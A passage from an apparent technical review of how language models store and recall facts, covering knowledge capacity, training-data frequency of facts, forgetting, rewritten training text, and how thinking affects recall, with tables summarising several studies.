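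Such a model can still learn from more text. In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then memorized less about each passage and learned patterns that apply to many passages. Loss on new text can therefore keep falling while the number of stored facts stays about the same. Before capacity is full, more text does add facts, because each fact appears more often in training. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about ten times as much text as Chinchilla, so it may well have stored more common facts despite its smaller capacity.

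Mixture-of-experts models also weaken the link between compute and knowledge, because their compute depends on the active parameters while their knowledge capacity depends on the total. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, has 20 times as many parameters as a dense model that uses the same compute per token. After the 1.3-fold reduction in capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it can store about 15 times as much knowledge.

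The next table compares three designs that each use 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The capacity figures assume 2 bits per parameter, with the same reduction for the mixture-of-experts model. The scores come from Li's separate fits for dense and mixture-of-experts models.

| Design | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter (total) | Capacity (billion bits) | Score from Li's fit (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
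| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 16 | 38 |
| Dense, 70 billion parameters | 1.7 trillion | 24 | 140 | 52 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 1 trillion in total, 50 billion active | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 | 1,540 | 72 |

The predicted scores differ by 34 points at the same compute, but the real gap would probably be smaller. Li's fit depends only on model size, so it predicts 72 percent for the largest model however little text it was trained on. At 2.4 tokens per parameter, that model would have plenty of unused capacity, and many facts would have appeared only once or twice in its training data. To correct the forecast, a developer needs to know how often the training text repeats the facts in question.

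## Allowing for how often a fact appears in the training data

Anyone forecasting a model's factual knowledge has to specify which facts the forecast covers. A vast number of web pages name Norway's capital, but very few mention where the Bolshaya Khopa river ends, so a model can easily learn the first fact in training without learning the second. Researchers call rarely stated facts long-tail facts, because a graph of how often facts appear has a few very high values followed by a long tail of low ones. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that scaling has improved average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist. An average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of common and rare facts in the test.

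### Early measurements of rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents relate to each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Their software identified the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

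Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on questions that had lost only a few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong. The second model had about 30 percent less training, which explains a little of the drop, but the experiment is still good evidence that frequency itself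 matters.

Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rare questions. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than 10^18 parameters, over 5 million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives 10^15, a thousand times fewer. The line rises slowly and human accuracy is far above BLOOM's, so a small change in slope would change the estimate greatly.

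The extrapolation also assumes that the training text stays the same. BLOOM's English text was 490 gigabytes, or roughly 120 billion tokens at four bytes each, whereas some later models with only 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the larger collection had the same mix of text, a fact found in 50 of BLOOM's documents would appear in about 6,000 documents in the larger collection and would no longer count as rare.

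Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a simpler measure of frequency, the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article on a question's subject. To build their test, PopQA, they took 16 types of facts from Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and put them into question templates. This produced about 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure.

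| Model | All PopQA questions (percent) | 4,000 least popular (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 20 billion parameters | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 35 | 19 |

A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 percent on questions about the least popular subjects, almost as much as the one with 20 billion. Larger models improved mostly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. Some of the correct answers on obscure subjects were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality. The comparison may also understate GPT-3's knowledge, because it received no example questions, while the GPT-Neo models received 15.

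Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models barely improve on rare facts, while Kandpal and colleagues found that size helps considerably there. The two papers define rarity differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Most questions in Natural Questions are about popular subjects, so even its rare questions may cover more familiar subjects than PopQA's. Bojie Li's 2026 test shows a similar contrast among newer models, which gain far more from size on moderately difficult questions than on the hardest ones.

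### What ten times as much text should add

A simple calculation shows why scores often rise by a similar amount each time the training text grows tenfold. Let D be the number of training tokens and f a fact's frequency per token, so that the fact appears f × D times in the training text. If the model learns a fact after k appearances, the rarest fact it learns has a frequency of k/D. Training on ten times as much text divides this cut-off by ten.

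Now suppose that a test's questions are spread evenly over five powers of ten in frequency. Each power of ten contains 20 percent of the questions, so lowering the cut-off by one power of ten adds 20 points. As a formula,

score = (log₁₀ D + log₁₀ f_max − log₁₀ k) / 5

where f_max is the frequency of the commonest fact in the test, and the score stays between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 100 exposures, for example:

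| Exposures now | Share of questions | Learned now | Exposures with ten times the text | Learned then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20 percent | No | 10 to 100 | No |
| 10 to 100 | 20 percent | No | 100 to 1,000 | Yes |
| 100 to 1,000 | 20 percent | Yes | 1,000 to 10,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 percent | Yes | 10,000 to 100,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 20 percent | Yes | 100,000 to 1 million | Yes |

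The score rises from 60 to 80 percent when the training text grows tenfold. Doubling the text would add 6 points. If a developer splits ten times the compute evenly between text and model size, the text grows only 3.16-fold, which adds 10 points. Any benefit from the larger model is additional.

The 20-point figure depends on several assumptions, and real training can break each of them.

The first assumption is that the questions are spread evenly across facts of different frequencies. In general, the gain from ten times the text equals the share of questions whose facts lie within one power of ten below the cut-off. Kandpal and colleagues found that most TriviaQA questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. If the questions were spread evenly over those three powers of ten, each tenfold increase in text would add 33 points while the cut-off was inside that range,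 and nothing once the cut-off had fallen below it. A test of obscure facts would show little gain at first and a large one later.

BLOOM's accuracy rose gradually with a fact's frequency, by roughly 30 points over three powers of ten, or 10 points for each, which contradicts the assumption that a fact goes from unknown to known at a sharp threshold. When accuracy rises gradually, ten times the text moves every group of questions up to the accuracy of the next more frequent group. The total gain is the accuracy just above the test's frequency range, minus the accuracy in its lowest group, divided by five. A sharp threshold gives (100 − 0)/5, or 20 points. If accuracy runs from 25 percent in the lowest group to 75 percent just above the range, the gain is only 10 points. The lower figure is a safer starting point for a forecast because it allows for rare facts that the model knows and common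 ones that it misses.

The additional text must also be new and of the same kind. Repeating the old text increases exposures but adds no new wordings, and adding computer code would hardly increase exposures to historical facts. Collecting web text from a different source may not help with rare facts either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' counts of relevant documents, so facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in the others.

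Finally, the model must have room for far more facts than a test samples, and rare facts far outnumber common ones. If a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the thousandth most common fact appears a thousandth as often as the most common one, ten times as much text brings ten times as many facts above the threshold for learning. A model that can store only about 2 bits per parameter will fill up if the text keeps growing and the model does not. Under this rule, splitting a tenfold increase in compute evenly between model size and text keeps the two in balance, because parameters and learnable facts both grow 3.16-fold.

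### Model size and topic frequency together

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models, including variants of the same model, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

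SourceVerify, an automatic service, checked the 8,913 references that the models produced by comparing details such as title, authors and year with scholarly databases. Another model judged whether each reference was relevant. The final score, from 0 to 1, is authenticity multiplied by relevance. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. The service matched the reviewers on 94.4 percent of 301 ratings and never classified an invented reference as real.

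For 16 dense models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the constants to give sensible scores, and S is the number of published works on the topic. The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores across the four model families. Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. The fit within each family is closer, at 74 to 94 percent, but each family contributed only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well by chance.

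The formula gives these scores:

| Published works on the topic | 70 billion parameters | 700 billion parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 million | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The gain from a larger model is greatest on topics that appear moderately often in the training data, where many facts are close to being learned. The gain is smaller when the model has learned almost none of a topic's facts or nearly all of them. A forecast that applies the gain measured on one topic to another could therefore be too high or too low.

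The constant 0.46 probably understates the effect of repetition, because S counts published works on a topic rather than exposures to each fact. A new paper usually adds new facts as well as repeating old ones, so ten times as many papers may mean much less than ten times as many exposures to each fact. The formula, in which multiplying the parameters by ten raises z as much as multiplying the published works by about 1,600, therefore probably exaggerates how much more size matters than frequency.

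Citation counts are more direct evidence that larger models recall rarer facts. The median paper among the references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. The smallest models hardly recalled references at all. Smith and colleagues could verify only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B, and its list for political science was almost entirely one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, which appeared eight times with different years.

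Smith and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded constants give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far larger than any model in the fit. The score of 0.43 also comes from at most ten references on a single topic. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all models), so the contrast between these two topics exaggerates how much frequency mattered for this model. Smith and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the model's high scores on nearly every topic.

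They found that across 65,026 scholarly concepts, frequency was proportional to rank to the power of −1.23. With that exponent in the capacity calculation, ten times the text would put roughly 6.5 times as many facts above the threshold, so capacity would fill somewhat more slowly than if the number of facts grew in proportion to the text. However, scholarly concepts may not be typical of facts in general, and all the references in the experiment were in English.

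### Predicting recall before training

A developer who has the training text can directly count how often a fact appears in it. In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such counts to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They tested the predictions on 21 public models and 3 of their own, using 12,671 facts of 15 types. To reduce the effect of wording, they asked about each type of fact in 20 different ways.

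Their predictor starts from the share of documents that mention the subject of a fact, P(s), the share that mention the answer, P(o), and the share that mention both, P(s,o):

I = P(s,o) × log₂ [P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

The first factor is larger for facts that appear often, and the logarithm is larger for pairs that appear together more often than they would by chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest, for example, that the location of Nvidia's headquarters is easier to learn than the location of Apple's, because "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts.

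As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 million documents, 100,000 mention a city and 1,000 mention both the city and a company based there. If 10,000 documents mention the company's name, the ratio inside the logarithm is 100 and I is 0.000066. If the name is ambiguous and 100,000 documents mention it, the ratio is 10 and I is half as large. About 65 percent more documents mentioning both the company and the city would make up for that reduction.

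The researchers take the logarithm of I and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a value they call MI. They then adjust for model size:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

where Φ is the number of parameters. For models with more than 1 billion parameters, SMI accounted for over 70 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² > 0.7), more than predictors based on repetition alone. Searching the training text took 15 days on 20 processors, which is a trivial cost next to a large training run. Outsiders can rarely use the method, because most developers do not publish their training text.

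The formula is better for comparing facts than for predicting how much knowledge a larger model will add. If Φ is the plain parameter count, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters raises the SMI of a fact with an MI of 0.5 only from 0.489 to 0.490. Estimating the effect of size would still require scores from models of several sizes.

Jiang and colleagues also report diminishing returns from more data and larger models, and evidence of an upper limit on how much a model can retain from pretraining alone. The formula's success is not independent evidence for such a limit, because they chose its form so that the benefit of size shrinks as models grow and SMI never exceeds MI. Their limit also applies to the kinds of training text they studied, which a developer can change.

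### Sudden jumps

Knowledge can also grow in jumps. In controlled experiments, models were trained on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Models below a critical size memorized very few of the biographies, while models slightly above it memorized most of them. The share of biographies also had a critical value, below which models learned almost nothing about the people even after long training and above which they learned quickly.

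A plausible explanation is that the model has too little capacity to learn everything in the text. A detail that makes up a tiny part of the text barely affects the average loss, so a small model can lower its loss more by using its parameters for common patterns in the web text. Once a larger model has learned most of those patterns, it can lower its loss most by using its remaining capacity for the biographies. Because the biographies are all about equally rare, the model starts to learn them at about the same time.

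These jumps break the assumption that a fixed number of exposures is enough, because a model trained below the critical share can see a fact many times and still not learn it. They matter most to a company that mixes its own documents into a large general collection. Its small test models might learn nothing from the documents, and the company would then be wrong to extrapolate that the full-sized model will learn nothing either. Testing several mixtures, including some with a much larger share of company documents, would help reveal such a jump. On a broad test such as TriviaQA, the facts come from many sources and vary widely in frequency, so jumps at different points should mostly average out.

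### Forgetting between exposures

Models partly forget a fact between exposures, but the threshold calculation leaves this out and simply adds exposures up. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They resumed training and added passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances. They tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about each passage.

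The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined. In the larger model, each tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure removed 14 to 26 percent of the original gain. Identical repetitions produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains generally faded faster, so the probability ended up at a similar level either way.

Larger models learned more from each exposure to a fact, but models that had already trained on more text did not. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned new facts no faster than one trained on about 170 billion. More text evidently helps by exposing the model to more facts more often, not by making it learn more from each exposure.

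Extending the forgetting curves to zero suggests that the larger model would lose everything it gained from seeing a fact after 70 billion to 1.2 trillion more tokens, and the smaller model after about 13 to 135 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are further apart than this, however long training lasts.

If models forget facts that reappear too rarely, adding more text of the same kind eventually stops helping. The gap between appearances depends on a fact's frequency, and more text does not shorten it. Suppose a model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact and forgets it completely after 100 billion tokens without seeing it again. The rarest fact it can learn appears once per 100 billion tokens, and the model reaches 100 exposures after 10 trillion tokens. Training beyond that point adds no rarer facts. If forgetting takes 1 trillion tokens,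 the limit is 100 trillion. Some developers already train on 15 trillion tokens, which would exceed the lower limit.

These limits are very uncertain. The researchers followed the forgetting for 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and the extrapolation reaches at least ten times further. They measured probabilities and did not test whether the models could answer questions. Models much larger than 7 billion parameters may also retain facts for longer. Using batches one-sixteenth the size cut the larger model's estimated forgetting time to between 2 and 9 billion tokens, so training settings matter too. A forecaster can reasonably expect forgetting to reduce the gains on the rarest facts, but has no firm figure for where the gains end.

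### Rewriting the training text

Developers can also make rare facts appear more often in the training data. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Reading, a method in which a model reads a document, proposes ways to study it, and writes new training text that follows each proposal. For a page about the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the model might write a timeline of the winners, a rhyme containing their names, and notes linking each winner to related ideas.

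Lin and colleagues first applied the method to the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of those pages, generating about 4 billion words for each rewriting method:

| Further training | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Original pages, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
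| Active Reading | 66.3 |

The original model scored 65.9 percent when it could read the relevant pages while answering, about the same as its score after Active Reading. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the low initial score did not come from a lack of capacity for these facts, although some of them may already have been stored but hard to recall.

Variety seems to matter more than repetition. Almost all the answers appeared in the generated text with every rewriting method, but Active Reading produced the least repetitive text. Scores from Active Reading were still rising at 4 billion words, by which point those from paraphrases and generated questions had levelled off.

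The researchers chose the pages that contained the answers, so the 66 percent does not measure general knowledge. When they added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia pages, recall of the original facts fell substantially. Raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text restored it.

Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, about 6 million articles, to produce a model called WikiExpert-8B:

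| Test | Llama 3.1 8B (percent) | WikiExpert-8B (percent) | Llama 3.1 405B (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7.3 | 23.5 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.5 | 82.7 |

WikiExpert-8B gained 16 points on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, but only 2 on Natural Questions and 4 on TriviaQA. It overtook a model 50 times its size on SimpleQA but stayed far behind that model on the other two tests. A forecast based on model size would have missed most of the SimpleQA gain, and using that gain to predict improvement on more common facts would have given too high an estimate.

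This took a lot of compute. The researchers generated 1 trillion tokens, or about 170,000 for each Wikipedia article. They combined these with 1 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining text and trained on the whole set four times, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that training took about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half the compute needed to train a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens from scratch. Generating the text would have added about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP if a model with 8 billion parameters wrote it, at two operations per parameter for each token.

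## Telling missing facts from facts the model cannot recall

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to produce it. Researchers call storing a fact in the parameters "encoding" and producing it when asked "recall". An ordinary closed-book score counts both failures as the same error. A forecaster needs to know which is more common, because more pretraining is the obvious remedy for missing facts, while better post-training or more reasoning before answering may be enough for facts the model already stores.

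### How WikiProfile tests one fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile that asks about each fact in several ways. One of its facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Six prompts test it:

| Prompt | What the model receives | Correct answer |
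|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage about the band, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question after the passage | The same passage, then a question asking for the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct, two wordings | Only a question asking which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse, two wordings | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians | Love and Money |

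The two prompts that include the passage are tests of encoding. Completing a passage is close to the pretraining task, so a model that has stored the fact should produce it most easily there. One of them adds a question, which helps chatbots that might otherwise continue the passage in another plausible way. The four questions asked without the passage are tests of recall.

Each model answers every prompt eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. With c correct and i incorrect answers, the score for a prompt is

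g = c / (c + i)

A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage prompts. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. Thinking is off during the encoding test because a model might otherwise work out an answer it had not stored. Models answer the four questions both with thinking off and with it on.

Suppose a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight and always answers the direct questions correctly. It answers the reverse questions correctly two times out of eight without thinking and six times out of eight with thinking. Such a model has encoded the fact but can recall it reliably only with thinking.

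Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions, starting from the introductions of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. It looked for facts that a reader could not guess and that would not change over time, and used web search to drop questions with more than one answer. The researchers then checked the most suspicious cases by hand, leaving 2,150 facts.

### What the models had stored

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. Eight of them appear below, including the four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The last column is the second column of figures divided by the first:

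| Model | Encoded (percent of facts) | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
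| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent (the paper's introduction) or 26 to 34 percent (its results section). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

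Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rule, since a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each prompt, and the results were independent, it would seem to encode 99 percent of the facts but know only 66 percent. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Still, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts in the direct order and 74 percent in reverse, but only 65 percent in both. Testing only the direct order would therefore show a much smaller recall problem.

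### The reversal curse

A model that can name the bassist of Love and Money may fail to name the band when given the bassist. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Changing the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so the direction of the question matters more than its phrasing.

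The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers gave the models four answers to choose from. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but cannot always produce the answer to a reverse question.

The multiple-choice result does not prove that, because once "Love and Money" appears among the options, a model can check it using the forward association from the band to its bassist, without a stored link from Paterson to the band. Lu and colleagues found that memorizing both directions takes as much capacity as memorizing two unrelated sets of facts, which also suggests that models may store the directions separately. Thinking could help in the same way, by letting a model write down candidate bands and check each one. With thinking,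 GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

### How much scale can still add

Calderon and colleagues infer that future gains may depend less on scale and more on helping models use what they have already encoded. For the facts in WikiProfile, encoding those still missing could add at most 2 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 5 for GPT-5, while perfect recall could add about 26 and 34 points.

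However, the Gemma results suggest that scale improves recall too. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled without thinking rose from 6 percent at 1 billion parameters to 47 percent at 27 billion. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, the share of all facts recalled rose by 12.6 percentage points. If the larger model had recalled the same share of its encoded facts as the smaller one, the gain would have been only 4.7 points, so better recall accounts for the other 7.9. Recall failures still grew as a share of all facts, which the paper emphasizes, because the smallest models had encoded few facts that they could fail to recall. The larger Gemma models may also have had more training, so size may not be the only cause.

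Seeing a fact more often in training may also make it easier for a model to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and, without thinking, recalled 84.6 percent of those it had encoded. For the least-viewed fifth, it encoded 94.5 percent but recalled only 63.3 percent of those. If the difference comes from how often the facts appear in the training data, training on more text should raise recall even after a model has encoded nearly everything on the test.

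The high encoding rates also depend on where the facts come from. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training. For example, in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained their largest model on Wikipedia 3.63 times over, but on only 88 percent of their main collection of web pages. A fact that appears on only a few ordinary web pages gets far fewer exposures, as the counts by Kandpal and colleagues showed, and a model is much less likely to have encoded it. Scores on moderately rare facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* still rose steeply with model size.

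The encoding test may overstate what models have stored, because a capable model could infer some answers from the passage before the missing answer (median length 100 words). The smallest Gemma model passed on only 14.3 percent of the facts, so a weak model can seldom infer the answer this way, but a stronger one can make better guesses. Testing models on passages about events after their training would show how often they guess correctly.

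The inference about scale is therefore reasonable if it is limited to whether the strongest models encode well-known encyclopedic facts. It does not justify predicting that a larger training run will add little knowledge, because such a run could still improve recall of common facts and encode many rare ones.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Naming a bassist takes no chain of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models that can answer with thinking on or off. Both settings use the same parameters, so any difference must come from how the model uses them.

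They first tested whether thinking helps simply by giving the model more computation before it answers. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent with the filler. On EntityQuestions, a test built from simple question templates, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

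The content of the thinking explains much of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any that gave away the answer. They then gave the model this short list with the question, with thinking switched off. The list recovered most of the gain from thinking, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was correct. Recalling related facts apparently makes the needed fact easier to recall. However, the model was more likely to give a false answer when its thinking contained false facts.

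### Why longer thinking often adds nothing

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 models on samples from SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, and on FRAMES, whose questions often require several facts. For most models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

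This experiment compared more thinking with less, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with none. When Zhao and colleagues also switched thinking off, their SimpleQA results largely agreed with those of Calderon and colleagues:

| Model | No or minimal thinking (percent correct) | Brief thinking (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 |
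| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The brief thinking averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens. With thinking, GPT-5 attempted more questions and also answered a larger share of those correctly, 74 percent instead of 45, so the extra attempts cannot explain its whole gain. The small Qwen models probably gained nothing because they had stored too few of the facts. Once a model has recalled most of what it can in a short period of thinking, further thinking adds little.

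Longer thinking often produced more false answers. Between the lowest and highest thinking settings on SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new false answers were to questions it had declined to answer at the lowest setting. In one case, its thinking first dated an event "maybe in 2005" and later treated that incorrect year as fairly certain.

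Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on what thinking can achieve. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the trained model holds I bits of information about which one is correct. Then, however long the model thinks,

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,000 possible answers, log₂ m is about 10. A model with no information about the answer must be wrong at least 90 percent of the time, and a model with 3 bits of information about it must be wrong at least 60 percent of the time. Thinking cannot add information that is not in the parameters, but the formula does not rule out that thinking can help when a model has stored the answer and cannot recall it directly.

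A search tool removes this limit. On a set of hard research questions, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent when it could search. Without search, nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens did not change its accuracy.

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate the written reasoning of two stronger models. They guided some of this reasoning with chains of Wikidata facts that connect each question to its answer. The abstract of the first version, *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, reports gains of 2 to 8 percent. The revised version reports gains of 6 to 14 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

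Those larger gains were measured by counting a question as correct if any of 16 attempts was. A user who gets one answer would see much less improvement. On a single attempt at SimpleQA, the original model scored 8.7 percent, the version trained on ordinary reasoning 9.4 percent, and the version trained with the Wikidata chains 7.8 percent. The clearest single-attempt gain, from 42.8 to 47.7 percent, was on ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions require several connected facts. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas therefore show that training and repeated attempts can help with questions that need several steps, which does not contradict the finding that longer thinking seldom helps a model recall a single fact.

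Training for reasoning can affect accuracy. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, found that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increased false answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that reasoning models also make more false statements than other models in long answers. But the effect depends on what the training rewards. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, but reinforcement learning can improve this.

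A forecast has to use the same thinking setting for every model on a curve. Switching from minimal to brief thinking added 21 points to GPT-5's SimpleQA score without more pretraining. If a curve joined an older model without thinking to a newer one with thinking, such a gain would look like an effect of training compute.

### Repeated and varied statements

The wording of the training text also affects whether a model can use a fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, further trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the training text repeated the same sentence in two formats. In the other, it contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

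The researchers then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only answers that said the vessel would melt, while lenient grading also accepted answers that just stated the fact about Zorvathine. After repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact without using it correctly. After varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

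Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve the model's answers to questions that required using the fact. More varied examples did help, even though they did not show how to apply the fact. Training on 24 different simple questions and rewordings reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

The difference was larger when the 4-billion-parameter model learned 20 facts one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts if every fact was taught with a repeated statement, compared with 46 percent if every fact was taught with varied examples. Switching the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing the text for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect.

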